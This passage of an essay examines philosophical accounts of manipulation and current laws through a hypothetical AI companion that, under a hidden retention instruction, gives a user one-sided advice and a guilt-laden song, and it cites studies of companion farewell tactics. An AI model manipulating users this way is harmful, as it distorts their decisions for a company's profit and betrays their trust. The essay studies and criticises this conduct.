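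Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that people can manipulate others without meeting Noggle's test. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student so condescendingly that she becomes afraid and stops thinking for herself. The principal believes that fear and submission are ideal for her, so by Noggle's test he is not manipulating her. Werner's more extreme example is Egon, who values only his own desires and is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. By the same test, Egon can deceive and frighten people without manipulating them. But if, in a moment of weakness, he is honest with someone, his honesty counts as manipulation because it leads her away from what he considers her ideal state.

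If we treat a companion's training objective as its belief about what is good for its users, a companion trained only to keep them subscribed would resemble Egon. Anything that kept Mara subscribed would be ideal for her by that standard, so it couldn't be manipulation. If the companion has no beliefs about what is good for her, the test can't be applied to it.

A sincerity test could still apply to people at the company, but the result would depend on how honest they were with themselves. A manager might sincerely believe that everyone is happier with a companion. The models in Williams and colleagues' simulations also justified harmful replies as good for the user. If those justifications counted as sincere belief, the test would excuse the replies.

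Werner also thinks the test gives too little guidance to people who want to avoid manipulating others. A designer could ask what she would want in Mara's position, but Mara may have different needs and values. Or she could ask what Mara would want given Mara's own values, but the test requires the designer to use her own standards.

Noggle later suggested using the influencer's standards to judge individuals and objective standards to decide public policy. Werner objects that this leaves no systematic link between the two uses of "manipulation". Objective standards are also a problem because many situations may have no objectively correct emotion. Still, they are easier to apply to a companion, because a reviewer can compare the guilt in the song with what Mara has told the companion about her friends and doesn't need to find out what anyone at the company believed.

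### What depends on the choice of account

The choice of account affects what would count as a remedy. If manipulation has to be hidden, the company could stop manipulating Mara by telling her clearly that the companion will try to keep her and how. If pressure is enough, the plea would still be manipulative after she was told. On Gorin's and Renzo's accounts, disclosure would help only if it enabled her to weigh her reasons better. Warnings about slanted autocomplete failed to protect people's attitudes, which suggests that disclosure often would not do this.

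The choice of account also affects what researchers should look for. A test that counts Google DeepMind's eight cues could miss the one-sided advice and the suggested phrase, which most of the accounts count as manipulation. To apply Klenk's account, or the condition Pepp and colleagues propose, a researcher would need evidence about why the system produced a message, such as its hidden instructions and training signals.

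Pepp and colleagues see an advantage for regulators in leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation. Officials could concentrate on the influence and what sustains it, without having to make unreliable judgements about someone's state of mind. But whether anyone at the company deserves blame will still depend on what they intended, knew or failed to check.

Whichever of these accounts is right, a manipulative farewell kept people chatting longer in the experiments, and Mara could lose the job even if no one intended it. The problem of intent also shrinks once the company learns what its companion is doing. If users complain that the companion's songs make them feel guilty about moving away, and the company leaves the system unchanged because renewals are up, the company has at least the combination of aim and recklessness that Baron describes.

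Designers can act before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. Anne Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence makes people call it manipulative, and then whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the companion's advice, the feature is the omission of a relevant fact. The developer could test for such omissions without deciding whether they are trickery, interference or indifference.

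## When manipulating a user is wrong

Advice that leaves out Mara's boredom at work may be manipulative without being morally wrong. Jongepier and Klenk point out that manipulation might sometimes be unproblematic or even desirable. Anyone who calls a manipulative act immoral therefore has to argue for it, by identifying what is bad about manipulation and what could justify it. They also have to account for art, because plays and songs work on people's emotions all the time and seldom wrong anyone.

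### How strong the objection to manipulation is

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. If manipulation is always wrong, the interrogator should not have done this, however many people the bomb would have killed. Kant's view that lying is always wrong is unpopular for the same reason.

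A weaker claim is that manipulation is always "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it is wrong to some extent but something more important can outweigh the wrong. Suppose a man tells his companion that he has been drinking and is about to drive home. The companion pretends to be distressed and begs him to stay and talk until he sobers up. On this view, the companion acted rightly, but a plain warning would have been better if it had worked.

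Other philosophers hold that manipulation is only presumptively wrong. In some settings the presumption disappears, and then there is nothing wrong with manipulation. Suppose the same man is playing a murder mystery with his companion, and it uses his fondness for a kindly vicar to distract him from the fact that the vicar is the killer. Nobody needs to regret this or look for a more honest way to run the game. In the unpublished paper *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) describes the difference as one between exceptions, which outweigh a wrong, and exemptions, which remove it.

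Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. She holds that the presumption against manipulation sometimes disappears, and that when it remains, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. This seems the best position because it fits both the drunk driver and murder mystery cases.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that it only seems bad because people think of the worst examples, when much of it eases awkwardness and helps people get along. His claim depends on defining manipulation broadly, but in ordinary speech "manipulative" is nearly always a criticism. He still needs to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

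If Baron is right, the company needs a justification for steering Mara with one-sided advice, and a few more months of subscription fees are not enough. But the song might not need a justification, just as the murder mystery doesn't.

### Harm and autonomy

Harm is the most obvious reason manipulation is wrong, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. If Mara turns down a job that would have suited her, she is worse off and the company has profited from it. But manipulation can seem wrong even when it helps someone, as when the woman in the earlier example shames her brother into joining a gym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only because of harm, though harm plausibly makes it worse.

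Someone who cares mainly about welfare can reply by judging the practice as a whole. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues on these grounds that manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with choices of their own. People usually know more about their own lives, while outsiders are likely to lack critical information, as the abstract puts it. On this argument, manipulating someone was a bad risk to take even if it happened to turn out well.

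The argument is harder to apply to a companion, which after a year has more information about Mara than most outsiders do. But it has only what she has typed, and almost none of that is about life in the new city. Its instruction to keep her subscribed also has nothing to do with her welfare. The argument would be weaker against a well-informed companion without such an instruction.

Another common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own decisions. This explains why the brother has a complaint even though he is fitter. But manipulation can also support autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have done the right thing, though it would still have been better to help her in some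 other way. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that the friend briefly reduced her autonomy to increase it overall.

Sarah Buss (2005) doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that manipulators leave people able to choose, and usually depend on that ability, because their plans work only if the other person makes a choice. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulative influence. Her best-known example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through behaviour that could fairly be called manipulation, and which they would not want to do without.

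Martin and Strudler, like Buss, discuss a darker example from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, then abandons her. Cordelia makes her own choices throughout, but he plainly wrongs her. If Buss is right, something other than lost autonomy must explain the wrong, such as his lies or how he treats her afterwards.

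Defenders of autonomy can answer that someone with false beliefs may choose freely and still fail to achieve her aims, which is a loss of autonomy in one reasonable sense. They can also say that the manipulation people would accept, such as some courtship behavior, is not the wrongful kind. But the limits of that acceptance are disputed. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly on grounds of autonomy, that some seduction is always presumptively immoral, even when it involves no force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperation.

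The advice keeps Mara from thinking about her boredom when she makes the decision, though she has no false beliefs about it. This is a loss of autonomy only if distorted attention counts as well as false belief. Counting it seems reasonable, because a reason she never considers cannot affect what she decides. Buss's point about consent also helps here. Mara might happily accept some flattery from a companion, as people do from friends, but it is hard to believe she would accept being steered away from a job to protect the company's income.

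### Using a person as a means

Claudia Mills (1995) writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers". An honest adviser mentions the higher rent because it bears on whether Mara should move. Under its instruction, the companion would mention the rent only because it might stop her, and it would give a worse reason if that worked better. Many philosophers connect this with Kant's principle that one should never treat a person merely as a means.

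However, Kant's own picture of a rational person is very intellectual. If respecting people means offering them only arguments, then nearly every emotional appeal is disrespectful, including a friend's tears. Massimo Renzo (2025) avoids this problem by changing what counts as using someone. In his view, manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends, rather than switching it off. The song about the empty chair could move Mara only because she is a loyal friend. Klenk gives an example from the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android called Ava exploits an engineer's capacity for love. She gets him to help her escape by pretending to love him, then leaves him to die.

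One objection is that some manipulators serve the other person's ends. A friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from her abusive partner is helping her do what she had decided to do. Renzo replies that the friend still treats her as someone who isn't free to choose whether to pursue her own goals, and so imposes on her the end of achieving them. This reply is persuasive when she has begun to reconsider for good reasons, but less so when she is frightened or exhausted and has asked her friends in advance to hold her to her decision.

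Noggle's simpler explanation is that manipulation is bad because the mistakes it causes are bad. But a person can make the same mistake by misreading a table of rents, and she won't feel that anyone has violated her. Renzo's account explains the difference, because nobody used her. His account applies to a companion, though, only if somebody has an end for Mara to serve. With the hidden instruction, there is such a person, but there might not be if the manipulation came from training that nobody aimed at keeping customers.

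### Relationships, character and other rights

The ways people may acceptably influence one another seem to depend on their relationship. People expect a salesperson to praise the goods but don't expect that of a doctor. Patricia Greenspan argues that the problem with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. This fits companions well, because Mara confides in hers as she would in a friend, while the company treats what she says as customer data. She would probably say less if both sides openly treated the conversation as a sales call.

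Greenspan's account is about unfair terms, and a company can't make a term fair just by publishing it. Stating in the small print that the companion may encourage continued use would therefore not be enough. A harder problem is that nobody has settled which terms between a person and a companion are fair. Greenspan also observes that people often recommend manipulation to those who cannot pursue their aims openly, such as women in a society that denies them power. The company has no such excuse, because it could ask Mara to stay and offer her a discount.

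Baron (2003) traces the fault to the manipulator's character, treating manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak up, for example by letting a guest drive home drunk. So a companion that avoided all influence would not be a good one. If Mara talked about the job without mentioning her boredom, the companion should bring it up.

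The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can also influence others too much by pestering them with sound arguments, which isn't manipulation. Baron can answer that the vice she describes concerns the method as well as the amount. But her account still seems to explain what is wrong with the manipulator's character better than what is wrong with the act, and Mara's complaint is about what happened to her. It is also unclear whether a companion has a character in the relevant sense, so the account applies more easily to the people who wrote its instructions.

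Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes wrongful manipulation wrong apart from its other bad effects. As Parmer reports, she argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right the person has against interference. She supports this with examples of people who worsen someone's reasoning without seeming to do wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will look cheap. A lawyer calls an expert witness who is both charming and knowledgeable. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe so that he will take foolish risks.

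Parmer replies that people disagree about whether such tactics are acceptable, so Gibert cannot assume they are. Even if they are acceptable, manipulation could still be wrong by default, because competitive activities have conventions that allow it for the sake of goods that all participants share, such as an exciting game. Gibert also argues that a negotiator who manipulates a hostage taker into surrendering owes him no apology. Parmer points out that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally wrong.

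Gibert's account also needs a list of rights. In one of her examples, Molly wants to date Tom, who is short. She truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer thinks it is arbitrary to accept that right while denying a right not to be manipulated.

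The example closely resembles the companion's advice, which also misleads with true statements. Mara may have other rights too, such as a right to control how the company uses what she has confided. If Gibert is correct, whether the company wronged her depends on whether it violated her rights. This makes the question more concrete, but it offers little help to a user who feels manipulated but cannot name a right that was violated.

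### Why plays and novels may work on our emotions

Iago wrongs Othello by playing on his feelings, but Shakespeare plays on the audience's feelings in *Othello* without wronging anyone. Plato feared that poets would corrupt people who took their words to heart. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) suggests that his fear seems odd today because people have come to separate works of art from products, expecting art to provide enjoyment and products to affect their lives.

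Emotion is part of how an audience understands art, not an extra that artists add to get past its judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Experience* (2023) includes, as an example of an aesthetic experience, feeling the deep suffering of Sethe, a character in Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*. A reader who felt nothing for Sethe would miss much of the book. Pity fits what happens to Sethe, so it helps the reader understand the story better.

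Consent is part of what makes it acceptable for art to upset people. People who buy a ticket for a tragedy have agreed to be upset, and they can leave at the interval. But they have agreed only to what they could reasonably expect. They could fairly complain if the theatre sold them life insurance in the last act, while they were still crying.

A known genre helps because people know what to expect. Todd makes a similar point about dating, where people know that others will try to look their best and can allow for it. A listener likewise knows that a ballad about leaving home will make home sound lovely. But it is less clear that knowing the genre puts people on their guard. Goetz, Bernhardt and colleagues (2025) found that people understood pictures less readily and were more surprised by them when the pictures were labelled as art. They conclude that art may invite people to reconsider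 their habits and engage with extreme ideas. That is one of art's merits, but it may also make it easier to change someone's mind with a song than with an argument.

Hymns, protest songs and war memorials all have aims beyond being appreciated as art, and most people don't find them wrong for that reason. *Carroll—A contemporary introduction—Chapter 4—Part 2*, an excerpt from Noël Carroll's textbook *Philosophy of Art* published by SK (2025), describes the most popular conception of aesthetic experience as disinterested attention to something for its own sake. This conception is about the audience's attitude, so the artist may still have other aims, and Carroll also says that people's responses to art can include more than aesthetic experience. Whether a work is wrong seems to depend on whether the audience can tell what its aim is and whether the emotion suits the subject. A protest song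 that makes its listeners angry about a real injustice meets both conditions.

It is hard to say how art changes people's minds. Spaid (2024), in *Values vs Emotions*, observes that people widely assume art broadens their views, but that there is too little theory about how it moves them to reconsider their beliefs. Until there is a better theory, we can't assume that a moving song only gives its listener reasons or only bypasses her reasoning, since it could do some of each.

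### A private song from a company that gains by it

Mara asked for a song about her decision, so she agreed to be moved and probably saddened by it. She did not agree to a song meant to keep her paying. Her consent therefore covers the melancholy tune and the memories of home, but not making her feel undeserved guilt so that she refuses the job.

The genre also protects Mara less than it would at a concert. Listeners know what to expect from songs about leaving home, but they have no settled expectations about a song written for one person by the same system that gives her advice and stores her secrets. Mara knows that the companion, unlike a concert singer, has a year's worth of notes about her friends, so she may take the line about them looking at her empty chair as an informed guess about how they would feel. That part of the song then works as testimony, which she may trust as she trusts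 the companion's advice.

The company gains if this listener makes a particular decision about her job, and she doesn't know that the song is meant to bring about that decision. This matters more than the fact that the company makes money from the song. Professional songwriters also profit from moving people, but usually because listeners enjoy the song, whatever they then do about their jobs. An advertising jingle has a commercial purpose too, but its audience recognises it as an advertisement.

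Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* opens with a case that resembles the song in some ways. In a scene from a book about pickup artists, a man called Ross Jeffries asks a waitress questions that bring back old feelings of attraction, then ties the feelings to certain gestures and objects so that he can call them up again when he wants. Shakespeare also ties strong feelings to a handkerchief, but unlike the waitress, who had come to work, his audience came to see a play, and he does nothing with their feelings after they go home. Mara is somewhere in between. She asked for a song, but if the companion mentions the empty chair whenever she brings up the job, it is using the song's effect outside the song.

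Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. We can apply the idea to the song by imagining the companion telling Mara, "The company earns more if you stay, and I wrote this to make you feel guilty about going." The verse about the chair would probably lose much of its force. The fairer verse, about the creaking stair and the street she can't picture, would keep its force after an equally honest introduction, because it reminds her of reasons she already has both to stay and to go.

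### Users who ask for a jealous or clinging character

Some users want a companion that sulks when they go out or begs them not to leave. They may find it exciting or funny, or be writing a story about a bad relationship. If a user asks for a jealous lover, the jealousy is part of a fiction she has chosen, as fear is part of a horror film. It is usually fine for one character to manipulate another, even if the user is playing one of them.

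It would be condescending to assume anyone who wants such a companion must be a victim. Sarah Skwire makes a related criticism of a book about manipulative marketing, suggesting its authors are too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves make choices they would not make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the lesson that worries about autonomy should not become a way of dismissing other people's decisions.

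But agreeing to a jealous character doesn't mean agreeing to everything the character might do. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews had created the character that threatened to kill itself, and the threat still frightened her. A user agrees to a story, and her consent doesn't cover the character's effects outside it. A jealous character may plead with her not to leave the castle in the story, but if it pleads when she types that she really has to go to bed, or when she tries to cancel her subscription, it is trying to influence her actual choices.

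In practice, it is hard to judge when manipulation within a story is wrong, because the story takes up the user's real time. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a companion that grabbed the user's arm in the story kept real people chatting for longer. A user might want the companion to plead with her to stay at bedtime as part of the game. If she knowingly asked for these pleas and can stop them with one plain sentence, they are probably acceptable, but it also matters whether she still wants them. A request made on the first evening is weak evidence of consent a year later, when she may be too attached to the character to tell it to stop.

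### Guilt that sends a user to bed

A nurse who starts work at six is still talking to his AI companion at one in the morning. It writes, "I'll feel terrible if you're exhausted tomorrow because of me." He feels guilty, goes to bed, and is glad he did the next day.

If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it does, this message would not be wrong. On the autonomy explanation, the answer depends on what the nurse has decided. The message helps him carry out his own decision if he has decided to be asleep by midnight and can't bring himself to stop, but it overrides his decision if he has decided to stay up. On Renzo's view, the message is wrong to some extent in both cases, because it steers him towards a goal instead of leaving him to decide whether to pursue it.

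Most who think the wrong can be outweighed care mainly about whether the guilt was necessary. The companion could have written, "It's one o'clock and you start at six. Shall we stop here?" That gives him a good reason to go to bed without claiming a feeling the companion may not have. A plain reminder would usually work, so a night's sleep justifies the guilt only if the companion has good reason to think reminders fail.

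Sunstein's point about outsiders also applies here, because the companion may not know why the nurse is awake. He may have swapped his shift or had bad news that he hasn't mentioned. Asking him would bring out the reason, whereas a guilt trip would send him to bed without giving it. Each time the guilt works, he also gets more used to looking after the companion's feelings, and the company could later use those feelings to keep him from cancelling.

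Suppose instead that he had told the companion in advance, "If I'm still here after midnight, guilt-trip me into going to bed." He would know what the message was for, and he could change the arrangement whenever he liked. It would then be something like an alarm clock he had set himself, and the presumption against manipulation would disappear.

### Changes that a user comes to endorse

Mara turns down the job. A year later she spends most evenings with her companion and sees her friends less. She says she is glad she stayed, and she thanks the companion for the song. It is natural to think that if she is happy with how she has changed, nobody else should complain.

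But the companion may have produced her approval too. Todd discusses a similar problem for Harry Frankfurt's view that, roughly, people act freely if they act on desires they want to have. Suppose neuroscientists secretly implant in a man called Jones both a desire to rob a shop and a desire to have that desire. If he robs the shop, he acts on a desire he fully endorses. But it seems wrong to say that he acts freely, because the neuroscientists gave him the endorsement too. Todd concludes that it matters how a person came to be as he is, not only what he is like when he acts.

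A user's later approval is not enough to justify influencing them, because otherwise the most thorough influence would be the easiest to justify. Mara might regret becoming slightly dependent on a companion, but would have no regrets if it had made her completely dependent. Bob's later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories, in Carroll and colleagues' example, hardly shows that it was right to convert him.

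A user's approval of how an AI companion influenced her isn't worthless just because the influence helped cause it. Other people influence everyone's values, so that argument would also count against education and friendship. A student who hated music theory may be grateful ten years later to the teacher who made her persist, and the teacher helped cause that gratitude.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as whether to have a child, change what a person cares about in ways she can't foresee, so she can't make them simply by asking what she would like. Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people facing such choices give some weight to their past, present and future values.

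A simplified example shows what happens to this idea when somebody else can shape the later values. Suppose Mara now rates moving at 6 out of 10 and staying at 4, and in a year would rate either life at 9. If her present and later ratings count equally, moving scores 7.5 and staying 6.5. She would be glad afterwards whichever she chose, so her later approval doesn't favour staying. Now suppose the companion makes her so attached to it that in a year she would rate staying at 10 but moving to a busy life without it at only 6. Staying then scores 7 and moving 6, although nothing about the job or the city has changed.

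Her approval counts for more if she would still approve after learning about the hidden instruction, and if she has friends and interests outside the companion to compare her present life with. It counts for less if she has drifted away from everyone who might have questioned it. The music teacher does well by these standards, since a student who has learned music theory can better judge whether it was worth learning. Dependence on a companion tends to make a user less able to judge whether it is good for her.

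### The verdicts on Mara's advice and song

The table applies each explanation to the one-sided advice and the verse about the empty chair, assuming that the companion produced both because of the hidden instruction. Defenders of these explanations might disagree with some of the resulting verdicts. The last column gives facts that would reverse each verdict.

| What makes manipulation wrong | One-sided advice | Song about the empty chair | What would reverse the verdict |
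|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong if it costs her a better life | Wrong for the same reason, and for needless distress | Good evidence that the move would make her miserable |
| Loss of autonomy | Wrong, because it distorts her attention; Buss would doubt this explanation | Wrong, because the guilt distorts how she weighs her reasons | She knowingly asked for one side, or for a song to test her resolve |
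| Using her as a means (Mills; Renzo) | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody aimed to keep her, and the companion chose its reasons for their bearing on her decision |
| Unfair terms (Greenspan) | Wrong, since she confided in it as an adviser | Wrong, since it turns her confidences against her | She accepted fair terms that openly allowed this |
| Bad character (Baron) | A fault in whoever wrote the instruction | The same | The people responsible wanted balanced advice and took care to provide it |
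| Infringing another right (Gibert) | Wrong if she has a right not to be misled | Unclear, unless it misuses what she confided | She has no such right, or has waived it |

The advice is harder to defend than the song. Mara asked for advice to help her make a decision, and nothing about the request suggested that she would hear only one side. A defender of the song can say that art is allowed to exaggerate and that Mara wanted to feel something. This excuses much of the song's sadness, but it doesn't excuse the company for using her guilt to influence a decision it profits from.

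Small changes to her requests could have made either the advice or the song acceptable. If she had written, "Give me the best case for staying. I'll ask you for the other side tomorrow," the same advice would have been what she wanted, provided the companion argued just as well for leaving the next day. If she had asked for the most heartbreaking song it could write about leaving her friends, to find out whether she could bear to go, the empty chair would have been fair, even if it made her cry. The company would still have been wrong to keep its instruction secret.

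Who wrote the song also matters. If one of Mara's friends had written the verse about the chair, it might still be a guilt trip. But the friend really would look at the empty chair on Sundays, and Mara would know why he wanted her to stay. She could tell him it was unfair, and he might apologise and help her pack.

Using the song to keep Mara from accepting the job would still be wrong even if the offer were a fraud and the companion had noticed that the employer's address didn't exist. Keeping her from accepting would then be in her interest, but the companion could do that by telling her about the address.

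Offering the fairer verse could also become wrong if the companion gave her another like it each night because the employer's deadline was approaching. The companion would then be using honest songs to make the decision for her.

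## Rules and safeguards against manipulation by companions

As of December 2026, most laws written for AI companions would not stop Mara's companion from giving her one-sided advice. California and New York mainly require notices and a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. The European Union and China ban some manipulation, but a regulator generally has to show harm as well as a manipulative method. Much of users' protection therefore depends on what companies do voluntarily and on whether proposed safeguards would work.

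### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulation. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, explains that a case must meet several conditions at once:

- A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
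- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

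Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, there must also be distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The European Union gives people in extreme poverty as an example of those in such a situation. The article does not list loneliness or attachment to a companion, so Mara, an adult with a job, would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

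Both bans apply to the provider, which puts the system on the market, and to the deployer, which uses it professionally. Mara's company is both provider and deployer. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act covers systems with a distorting effect as well as those with a distorting aim, and under its preamble nobody needs to have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" therefore does not necessarily excuse a company whose companion learned in training to make people feel guilty. The preamble makes some allowance for distortion that comes from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control. But a company controls how it trains its own model, so this allowance would probably not excuse the song about the empty chair.

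The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the guidelines, each case needs a separate assessment, and the ban does not cover lawful persuasion or manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm.

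The harm requirement would be the main obstacle in Mara's case. A regulator who obtained the hidden instruction could show what the company wanted, and could argue that leaving out her boredom impaired her ability to make an informed decision. But *Recital 29*, in the preamble to the European Union's Act, describes significant harm as sufficiently important damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Losing a much better-paid job might qualify, but losing a less boring job that paid slightly better probably would not, and neither would paying a few more months of subscription fees. The Act therefore mostly prohibits outcome harm, and does not cover process harm that leaves the user no worse off.

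### Influence that is slight but constant

A companion can influence someone a little every evening without ever causing a harm that looks significant. The preamble's passage on exploiting vulnerabilities says that significant harm can include harm that accumulates over time. Both bans use the same words for harm, so this plausibly applies to both.

Even so, the total may be small for each person. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say kept people about 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If the hint worked equally well every night, it would take up a little over eight hours of a user's time each year. Few people would call that significant harm, although it comes to more than eight million hours across a million users. The Act mentions harm to a group of persons, but it does not specify whether many trivial losses can add up to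 significant harm.

The requirement that a decision be distorted is also hard to apply to gradual influence. Someone who sees her friends a little less each month may never decide to drop them. A regulator would have to pick out particular decisions, such as declining an invitation, and argue that the companion changed them.

Older consumer laws handle this better in some respects. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) bans practices that materially distort consumers' economic decisions, even if they cause no significant harm. It could apply to a plea that stops Mara cancelling her subscription, though it fits her decision about the job less well. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury. Under its 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm is not ordinarily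 enough.

### California and New York

California's governor approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It applies to anyone who makes such a system available to users in California, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

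Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person could otherwise believe it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report annually on how they deal with users' suicidal thoughts.

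People who suffer an actual injury because an operator broke the law can sue, according to the California Legislature. *SB 243 (Padilla)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, lists the remedies that the final law kept: a court order, legal costs, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But Mara could not sue over the one-sided advice, because the law doesn't forbid it. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals and encouraging them to use the companion more, but the legislature removed that requirement.

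New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, both when an interaction begins and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The requirement applies to adults too, unlike California's three-hour reminder. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces both sections and only has to show that the notice or the procedure was missing.

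A second New York measure deals with manipulation much more directly, but only for minors. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would bar companions from flattering minors, making emotional appeals to them or encouraging them to isolate themselves. It would also bar companions from using personal matters the minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The bill defines companions broadly enough to include general assistants. A court could impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order the company to destroy algorithms it had trained on unlawfully obtained data.

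The New York State Senate's contents list for the *General Business Law* now includes an article with the same subject and number as the bill, which suggests that the bill has become law. Under the bill's text, these limits take effect on 1 January 2027, so they do not yet apply.

### China's rules on human-like interaction

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt if they don't do this. Latham & Watkins, whose *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the measures article by article, think the rules probably do not extend to providers based abroad.

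Article 8 bans using emotional manipulation or other means to get users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. It also bans pandering to users excessively, making them dependent and damaging their real relationships. A full Japanese translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), likewise makes harm to the user part of the ban on manipulation. But an English summary on a Chinese government website, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), lists infringing users' rights as a separate offence. Under that reading, a regulator would not have to prove harm. The two full accounts are probably more accurate, because the newspaper was condensing Article 8.

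The ban also applies only if the decision is unreasonable. Mara could reasonably stay near her friends, so the company could argue that its advice led her to a sensible decision, even though the advice left out her boredom. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a draft of the rules also named algorithmic manipulation and misleading information. The final article doesn't list them separately, though "other means" could include both.

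Two other articles are easier to enforce. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to control users' psychology, induce dependence or replace social contact. A document that set such a goal would be strong evidence of a violation, even if no user had been harmed. Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to leave. It also forbids them from obstructing users by continuing the interaction after they ask to leave, which closely matches the farewell tactics.

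Fines under the Measures are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and 200,000 yuan when a violation damages someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would matter far more to a large company than a fine.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | What a regulator or user must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques | The technique, a distorted decision, and actual or likely significant harm |
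| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | The same | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Notices, suicide procedures, protections for minors | A breach of these duties, plus an injury if a user sues |
| New York, Article 47 | Operators of AI companions | Regular notices and suicide procedures | A missing notice or procedure |
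| China, Article 8 | Providers of continuing emotional interaction | Manipulation into unreasonable decisions | The manipulation, the decision and, on the likelier reading, harm to the user's rights |
| China, Article 19 | The same | Obstructing a user who wants to leave | The obstruction |

### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein argues in *Manipulation as Theft* (2022) that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. A legal right of this kind could help someone like Mara even if she could not prove that the job would have suited her, because her complaint would be about how the company influenced her.

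Sunstein is more cautious about turning the moral right not to be manipulated into law. Lying and cruelty are not generally illegal, and a law against all manipulation could be vague and too broad. He suggests that legislators start by banning particular practices, because he sees some manipulation as disguised theft that takes people's money or time without their genuine agreement.

A hidden instruction to discourage users from cancelling would be a good first thing to ban in companions. It takes users' money, a regulator can find it in a document, and an honest company would lose little from the ban. Hints made when users say goodbye take their time in much the same way. The comparison with theft is less helpful for the song, because Mara may lose an opportunity, but the company doesn't gain the job she turns down.

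A general right would still have the advantage of covering practices that companies invent after a list is written. But judges would have to choose among the competing accounts of manipulation, and companies could not easily predict the result. It therefore seems better to start with a list of specific practices and add new ones as researchers discover them.

### What developers have committed to

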